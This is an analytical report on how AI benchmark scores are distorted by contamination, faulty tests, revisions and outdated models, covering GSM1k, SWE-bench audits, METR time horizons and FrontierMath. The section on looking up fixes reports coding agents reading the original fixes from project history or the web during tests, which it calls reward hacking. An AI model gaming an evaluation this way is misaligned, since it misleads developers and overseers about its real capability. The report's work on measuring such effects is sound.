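average log-likelihood = (1/c) × the sum, over all tokens, of log p(token, given the text before it)

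Here *c* is the number of characters, which makes the result comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. A value closer to zero means that the model predicts the text better.

Both checks can mislead. A model may easily predict a formulaic problem it has never seen, and it may have learned a solution without being able to recite the question. Zhang and colleagues found that two versions of one model, Mixtral-8x22b, assigned GSM8K the lowest and highest likelihoods, yet both did worse on new problems by similar amounts.

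Evaluators can also check for contamination by comparing scores on items published before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *AGIEval* (2023) did this for GPT-4 with questions from China's college entrance exams, but left out three subjects that had too few questions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically creates new items from facts that changed after a model's cutoff.

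A model may score lower on items published after its training cutoff only because they are harder. Suppose a model scores 93% on old items and 80% on new ones. An older model, trained before either group appeared, can serve as a control. If the older model also scores 13 points lower on the new items, they are probably just harder. If it scores only 3 points lower, contamination is a likely explanation for much of the other 10 points. Comparing old and new items also fails as a check for contamination if the stated cutoff is wrong, if the developer added newer text in later training, or if a "new" item copies an old one.

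### GSM1k, a fresh test of the same kind

An evaluator can avoid the problem of dates by writing a parallel test, a new set of items that matches the old one in content and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 grade-school math problems written without the help of language models.

Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and received instructions on how many steps the new problem should take. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. After a further quality audit, the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

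People found it hard to tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on it, whatever its size. The leading models of 2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just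 one model.

A model whose score drops may still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems. A drop also doesn't prove that the test was in the model's training data. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K items tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A version of Mistral trained to reason through mathematics had one of the largest drops, yet it did not assign the items especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training taught it GSM8K's style of reasoning but not the problems themselves.

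A parallel test has sampling error too. A score of 90% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a drop of about a point could be chance. A parallel test can also become contaminated over time. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to developers' servers to test commercial models, so they kept a few unused problems in reserve in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it.

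### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks offer detailed evidence for more recent models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created in August 2024.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used for grading. The human programmer's fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution. The original SWE-bench contained many unclear reports and unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for the Verified set.

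The best published score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 problems:

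| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the report never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one case, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A programmer who fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail the tests. In another case, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

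The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, and faulty tests can make a model struggle, so the share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably lower. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the best model had reached.

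OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of these problems needed a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the bug report, the gold patch and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check was used to find cases where GPT-5 had given away too much. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. When given only a problem's identifier, Gemini produced the description and the exact code change.

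Some of OpenAI's examples are weaker than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines word for word, but those lines were in the project's public code before the fix removed them, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the benchmark. The examples establish that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model recognised or how many points this added to any score.

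Unfair tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. Contamination can also help a model pass an unfair test, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a function name that no one could work out from the report. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

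### Looking up the fix

SWE-bench Pro also uses bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects, so an agent may be able to find the fix during the test. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran the benchmark in its usual harness and again in a stricter one, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Claude Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the stricter harness. This is the source of the reported 14% fall, which is 14.1 percentage points, or 16% of the original score.

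Cursor's strict harness restricted internet access, though agents could still download software packages from approved sites. It also removed each project's history, a record of every change to the code, which in some test images included the later fix. The 14.1-point fall is therefore the combined effect of both restrictions. If each score comes from one attempt at each of the 731 problems that Cursor examined, the fall is far larger than sampling error would produce.

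Cursor also had a model read the logs of Opus 4.8's 731 attempts, without showing it which had passed. The model judged that Opus had found the fix online in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. It also judged that Opus had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of the successful attempts.

Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus's successes, or about 55 points of its original 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor blocked the usual ways to find them. If the restrictions did not change the results on other problems, Opus could still solve about three-quarters of the problems for which it had looked up the answer.

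Some of the fall may also be unrelated to leaked answers. A programmer normally reads documentation online, and a bug report may link to a screenshot or a discussion. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that blocking the web can remove context an agent needs, but treats leaked answers as the greater risk. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5. However, that model's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't treat the higher score as reliable.

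The data company Datacurve also found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 read the stored fix in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). In Cursor's test, though, the strict harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point, another sign that a model may look at an answer without needing it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, also describes agents that could find fixes online or in the project history.

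When a model finds answers during a test, its developer can mistake the higher score for progress. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The staff became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not moved, and they found that the model had been reading fixes from the project history.

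Access to the history doesn't help every model. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a weaker coding model scored slightly lower with the history commands switched on, apparently because it used them poorly. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), four Qwen models all scored higher when the prompt told them how to use the history. Jain likewise found more lookups when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

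SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later fixes from its test images, but Cursor used older copies. Two evaluators who ran SWE-bench in 2026 may therefore have given their agents different chances to find the answers.

### Leaked answers in medical tests

Research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, have the same problem with exam questions. Wang and colleagues tested one, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks and recorded three kinds of leak: search results that pointed to benchmark or exam sites, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that contained both question and answer.

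To detect leaked answers, the researchers matched web addresses against known patterns, measured the longest stretch of text shared by the question and the web page, and had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer. On one benchmark, people checked the model's judgments. Every leaked answer it reported was real, but it missed about one in six.

The agent found a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams, but for about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. The rate also depends heavily on the agent. On MedQA, another older benchmark, the rate was under 3% for Tongyi, but Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

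Wang and colleagues estimate, by comparing questions with and without leaks, that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions for which its searches returned benchmark sites (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%), perhaps because it searched more when a question was difficult.

Web access raised the total score by much more than the estimated effect of leaks. On MedMCQA, it raised Tongyi's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. Most of that gain probably came from ordinary medical information, which a research agent is supposed to find.

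### How exposure distorts progress over time

HumanEval was new when Chen and colleagues tested Codex on it in 2021. Its problems have been public ever since, so a model from 2026 could have been trained on them. If the later model scores higher, part of the difference may come from that exposure. Part may also come from better search skills, because a newer agent may find answers during the test that an older one couldn't.

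Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, show how large this effect can be. Jain gives these scores for models at high effort settings, where the setting is known:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
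| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 77.80% | 74.40% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one, where Cursor restricted access to the answers. About 60% of the apparent progress disappeared under that restriction. Composer 2.5 also ranked ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but behind it in the strict one.

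Effort settings show a similar pattern. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort added 8.1 points in the standard harness but only 2.8 in the strict one. Much of the gain from extra effort may therefore have come from searching more for the fix.

Developers can reply, with good evidence, that newer models also do better on fresh items. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, so exposure to the test questions explains little of their high GSM8K scores. GPT-6 Astra also scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's Semi-Private games in the same Standard harness. Training on the public games could have helped Astra, but leaked answers seem unlikely to explain a gain of that size on games that are not public.

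Cursor's strict results support the reply less firmly. The harness blocks lookups, but the bugs are old and public, so the 6.0-point gain could still include fixes that the models remembered from training. Jain also gives no error bars for that gain. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that models have improved, but a gain on fresh items doesn't justify quoting the larger gain on exposed ones. A forecaster who used the standard scores would estimate more than twice as much progress as one who used the strict scores. Leaks that raise only the older score make progress look smaller than it was.

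### What to report about exposure

Developers sometimes disclose the problem in a footnote. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and that Anthropic's checks for Opus 4.7 flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. He argues that each leaderboard score should come with an audit trail that covers known faults, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. For exposure, a reader needs to know:

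- when the items, and any public sources behind them, first appeared
- the model's training cutoff, including any later training
- which contamination checks the evaluator ran, and what they found
- whether the agent had internet access or could reach the answers in its test environment
- the score on clean items, with their number and how the evaluator chose them

Whether a model could have trained on a test item depends on both the item's publication date and the date the model's training data ends. An item published in March 2025 is new to a model whose training data ends in January 2025, but it may be in the training data of a model whose data ends a year later. A benchmark correctly described as "uncontaminated" at publication can therefore be contaminated for a later model.

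Reporting that internet access was disabled isn't enough for a coding benchmark, because the fix may also be in the project's history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* reports that its evaluators blocked both web retrieval and the commands that display the history. Where they couldn't block those commands, they searched the logs afterwards and counted any success that had used one as a failure. This rule is strict, since an agent may have looked at the history and still worked out the fix itself.

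The score on the clean items needs its own error bar. If only 120 of 500 items are clean and a model solves 80% of them, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. The clean items may also be harder or easier than the others, so an evaluator comparing an old model with a new one should report both models' scores on the same clean items.

Besides withholding items, Bean and colleagues recommend building contamination tests into the benchmark and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text, to its files. Developers can search for the string and remove those files before training, but the search will miss copies of the questions that lack it.

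### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026, NIST began the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on tasks their developers cannot see. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites researchers and companies to supply unpublished data with a task to perform on it, and invites developers to submit models. NIST runs the tests itself and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

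AITE is still very small. It started with three tests, all involving image analysis, and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. For now, AITE offers no replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so a developer who expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

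NIST warns against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, and says a published score is not an endorsement. Its road map also says results will identify each model by name. Unless NIST adds the exact snapshot, readers may not know which version was tested.

Keeping test items hidden prevents a developer from training on them, but not from training on similar material or improving a model through repeated submissions. It also prevents outside researchers from checking the items, so they have to trust NIST and its data providers to find any faults. OpenAI's engineers could find the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them.

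## Benchmarks that are corrected or replaced

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of the 82 faulty problems in it. The organisation behind a benchmark can instead correct the test or the analysis and republish old results with new figures. A model's score then changes even though the model is the same.

### What the evaluator has to redo

An evaluator may restate a benchmark result because of a wrong answer key, a broken test, a new scoring rule, a new set of items or a new statistical analysis. The cause determines whether the evaluator can work from saved results or has to run the models again.

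| What changed | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Answer key, grader or automatic tests | Grades the saved answers again |
| Scoring rule | Recalculates the scores, if the saved results are detailed enough |
| Statistical analysis | Recalculates from the saved results |
| Wording of an item | Runs the models again on that item |
| Set of items | Drops the removed items and runs the models on the new ones |

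In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, its benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. Epoch did not retest weaker models, so their scores could still be too low by about two percentage points, the value of one problem.

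### METR's two revisions

METR changed its time horizons twice in early 2026. In January it moved to a larger set of tasks, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or the estimated human time of another 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. These are some of the 50% horizons before and after:

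| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |

METR also switched to different test software. To measure the effect, it ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both. METR therefore attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance.

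The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the steeper trend comes from the choice of tasks.

For the period since 2024, METR's new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89, which raised the yearly increase from about tenfold to about 17-fold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster estimates as the most important news in the update and contrasts them with METR's old doubling time of seven months. That older figure covered 2019 to 2025, so most of the contrast between seven months and 89 days comes from choosing a more recent period.

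The second revision, in March, corrected a mistake in the statistics. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope, or how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitting method included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50% at 16 hours if the slope is 1, but at about 12 hours if the slope is 1.25. The penalty therefore lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models, whose results lie mostly above 50%, and tended to shorten those of weak ones.

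Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six to nearly 98 hours. METR added the model to its tracker on 20 February, then corrected a mistake on 3 March, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The corrected figure also depends on choices that are not mistakes. Using only the unpublished tasks would lower it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public optimisation tasks. METR also suspects it has overestimated the length of many of its longest tasks, and a rough adjustment for this would cut the horizon by 25–40%. All these alternatives lie within the confidence interval. The "12 hours" figure will probably be restated again.

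### A new leader on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize revised its launch results for ARC-AGI-3 within weeks. In the March 2026 version of its paper, the best score was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, it was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The revised results still supported the claim that leading models could barely play the games, but no longer showed Google's model as the best at them.

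Such small scores also make ratios unstable. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is about 169 times the first figure and 125 times the second, but the gain is about 62 percentage points over either one.

### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores.

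Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that on 12 June Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of the 43 are public examples, so scores are normally based on the other 41.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked similarly on the new version but scored higher across the board. That is what one would expect if many of the errors had caused the grader to reject correct solutions. Four systems have published Tier 4 scores on both versions. The numbers of solved problems below are calculated from the percentages:

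| System | Original set | Corrected set | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% (18 of 48) | 58.5% (24 of 41) | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 78.0% (32 of 41) | 13 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 8 |

The original scores for GPT-5.4 Pro and the two GPT-5.5 models come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Pro's corrected score. The remaining figures come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, which took its corrected scores from a secondary leaderboard.

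Digital Applied concludes that GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled mostly because its correct answers were no longer marked wrong. The number of problems solved gives some reason to doubt this. Removing faulty problems raises the percentage but can't add to the number solved, and Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 13 more than before, so at least one of the newly solved problems was one Epoch had not changed. If each score comes from a single run, chance or different test settings must explain part of the rise.

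The order of these four systems also changed. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the original set and 14 points behind it on the corrected one. Rankings may well be similar across the whole leaderboard, as Epoch states, but a claim about which of two models with close scores is better may not hold on the corrected set.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

A chart of record scores on Tier 4 would have to combine the two versions:

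| System | Score | Set | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | about 5% | Original | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original | Epoch's usual scaffold |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original | Run by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original | Tested before release |
| Google's AI co-mathematician (May 2026) | 48% | Original | No limit on computing |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | Corrected | |
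| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected | |

The GPT-5 Pro score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI explains in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand because its usual connection kept timing out.

Google's system scored 75.6% on the corrected set, 22 points below Astra. The record's apparent rise from May to September was about 50 points, and the other 28 came with the change of benchmark version and any differences in how the system was run. Someone who wrote in May that AI could solve fewer than half of these problems was relying on a score that was far too low.

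Each part of the series still gives good evidence of progress. On the original set, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18. The faulty problems lowered both models' scores, so they probably didn't cause the gain. On the corrected set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 24 of 41 problems and Astra solved 40. But the series can't support a single growth rate from 5% to 97.6%.

The 41-problem set is also too small to show which of the top models is better. Claude Fable 5's score of 88% is consistent with solving 36 problems, four fewer than Astra. Even if Astra solved those 36 and four others, a split that one-sided would occur about one time in eight between two equally good models.

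Epoch declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). AI systems have solved every problem in the tier at least once, which is a best-case result for all the systems combined rather than the score of any one system.

A harder benchmark with a similar name, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), has already appeared. It consists of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. A reader who sees only "FrontierMath" might think that Astra's score had fallen from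 97.6%, although solving two open problems is arguably the greater achievement.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark it had recommended in February, and judged about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken. This figure covers the whole benchmark, while the 59.4% from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covers only part of that one.

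A model can pass a broken task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's standard harness. If 30% of the tasks are broken, Opus must have passed more than half of those, even if it passed every sound task. It may have looked up the original fixes, or the faults may not have affected its solutions. Some tests may also have been too lenient. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score, and the 30% figure alone is not enough to tell which.

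OpenAI competes on this benchmark, and a developer gains if a benchmark on which its rivals do well loses credibility. This doesn't make the audit wrong. OpenAI had to withdraw its own recommendation, and it has the engineers to read hundreds of coding tasks closely. But deciding whether a test is unfair takes judgement. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of the tasks, including some that OpenAI considered sound, without being told its verdicts. Evaluators could then report each model's score both on all the tasks and on only those the reviewers accept.

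FrontierMath has a related conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for its development and has access to some of the problems. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 and compared results on the two sets. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant, and the results give no sign that access helped.

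### Many benchmarks on one scale

When a benchmark becomes too easy, evaluators stop running new models on it, and its series ends. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) continues the series by placing results from different benchmarks on a common scale. Ho and colleagues described the method in December 2025. It gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is

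score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. The index includes about 40 benchmarks, according to Benchmark Explorer's *GPT-5.5*.

The calculation works only if some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose an early model took an old test, a late model took a new test, and a middle model took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both slopes are 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 2.

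| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | not run | 3 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 4 |
| Late | not run | 73% | 6 |

With a slope of 1, a score of 73% means the model's ability is 1 above the test's difficulty, 88% means 2 above, and 27% means 1 below. The middle model's 88% on the old test gives it an ability of 4. Its 27% on the new test gives that test a difficulty of 5, so the late model has an ability of 6. The early and late models both scored 73%, on different tests, but the late one is 3 points more able. The formula predicts that the early model would score 12% on the new test and the late model 98% on the old one. With real data, the slopes are unknown too, so the index needs many overlapping results.

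Because of those links, a change to one result can also alter another model's estimated ability. Suppose the evaluators correct errors in the new test and rerun only the middle model, which now scores 50%. The test's estimated difficulty falls to 4. If they keep the late model's old score of 73%, its estimated ability falls from 6 to 5. If they rerun it and it scores 88%, the estimate stays at 6.

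Epoch re-estimates the index as new results arrive, so published values can change. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reports a value of 159 for that model soon after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, while another Epoch page from September gives it 167. To measure the gain from GPT-5.5 Pro to Astra, a forecaster should take both values from the same edition of the index rather than subtract 159 from 166 or 167.

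A single ability value also doesn't show how a model's skills vary by subject. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. Lee also reports values for particular subjects, and Astra has 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A company that used only the overall index to choose a model for writing software could pick the weaker one.

Ability estimates are also very uncertain when a score is near a benchmark's ceiling. Astra scored 40 of 41 on Tier 4, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 99.6%. With a slope of 1, that interval would put its ability anywhere from 1.9 to 5.4 points above the test's difficulty.

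### How to restate a result

Anyone who publishes or repeats a restated score should name the version of the benchmark. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a score of 98% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" and included "(v2)" only in a chart label. A version number may not be enough to identify a result. METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 when it corrected its curve fitting in March, so Claude Opus 4.6 has two Time Horizon 1.1 results, 14.5 hours and 12 hours, which can be told apart by the date of the estimate. Epoch, by contrast, gave FrontierMath a new version number even when it only updated its testing software.

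When a benchmark result changes, the old figure should stay visible next to the new one, with the reason for the change. Otherwise, a reader who finds 14.5 hours in a February article and 12 hours on METR's site can't tell whether the journalist made a mistake. Epoch still hosts the original FrontierMath page, labelled as old, and METR's tracker shows results from both sets of tasks.

Evaluators should also rerun old models on the corrected test where they can. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For its long-run trend, METR combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models, and said so. When a full rerun costs too much, running a few models on both versions gives readers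 a rough idea of how far the correction moved the scores.

A chart should have a gap or separate lines where the two versions meet, and nobody should calculate a growth rate across the break. The same applies within a version if the test conditions changed. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens to work with on FrontierMath and reran only some of the recent strong models, so even the original series has a smaller break.

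Old figures can also remain on a page that publishes revised figures. METR's tracker lists Time Horizon 1.1 as current, but an answer further down the same page still gives the original estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, which is more than an hour below the January estimate.

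## Old results and newer systems

An accurate score can still mislead once better systems have come out. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on a set of visual puzzles in May 2025. Anyone who quotes that score in October 2026 as evidence of what AI can do is describing a model that OpenAI has replaced several times.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far academic research trails the best available models. The figures below come from the September 2026 version of the audit.

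### What the audit found

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT". The search returned 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law or coding. This left 18,574 papers. They also labelled a sample by hand to check the model's output.

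They measured distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index:

gap = index of the best model available at the time of the test − index of the strongest model in the paper

The median gap between the models tested and the best available was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six tested the best model available. The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication, while the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year. Researchers were therefore moving to better models, but the models they tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

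An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes it.

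The 52.5% figure is corrected because DeepSeek's model missed about a quarter of the class-level abstracts that the human coders recognised. If only one coder's labels are used as the standard, the figure is 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is a fair summary.

Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process, only 877 (18.4%) gave the date of the test. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding.

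### Older models, weaker tiers and unreported settings

The simplest cause of the gap is that researchers test a model after a better one has come out. In the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older in 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, but most of those papers name it only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5. A rule that accounts for the paper's date lowers the median gap to 9.01 points.

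Developers also sell cheaper and more capable versions of a model side by side, and researchers may test the cheaper one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The audit counts this as tier lag if the stronger version was already available and the two were released within 90 days of each other. The median tier gap was 12.63 points in 4,014 papers, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the dataset are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

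Papers also often leave out the settings used to test a model. Only 23 of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode (2.2%) stated whether it was on. Among full texts, 21.2% did, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools said whether the model had access to any. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill such gaps. Some of the researchers who left out a setting may still have used the strongest configuration.

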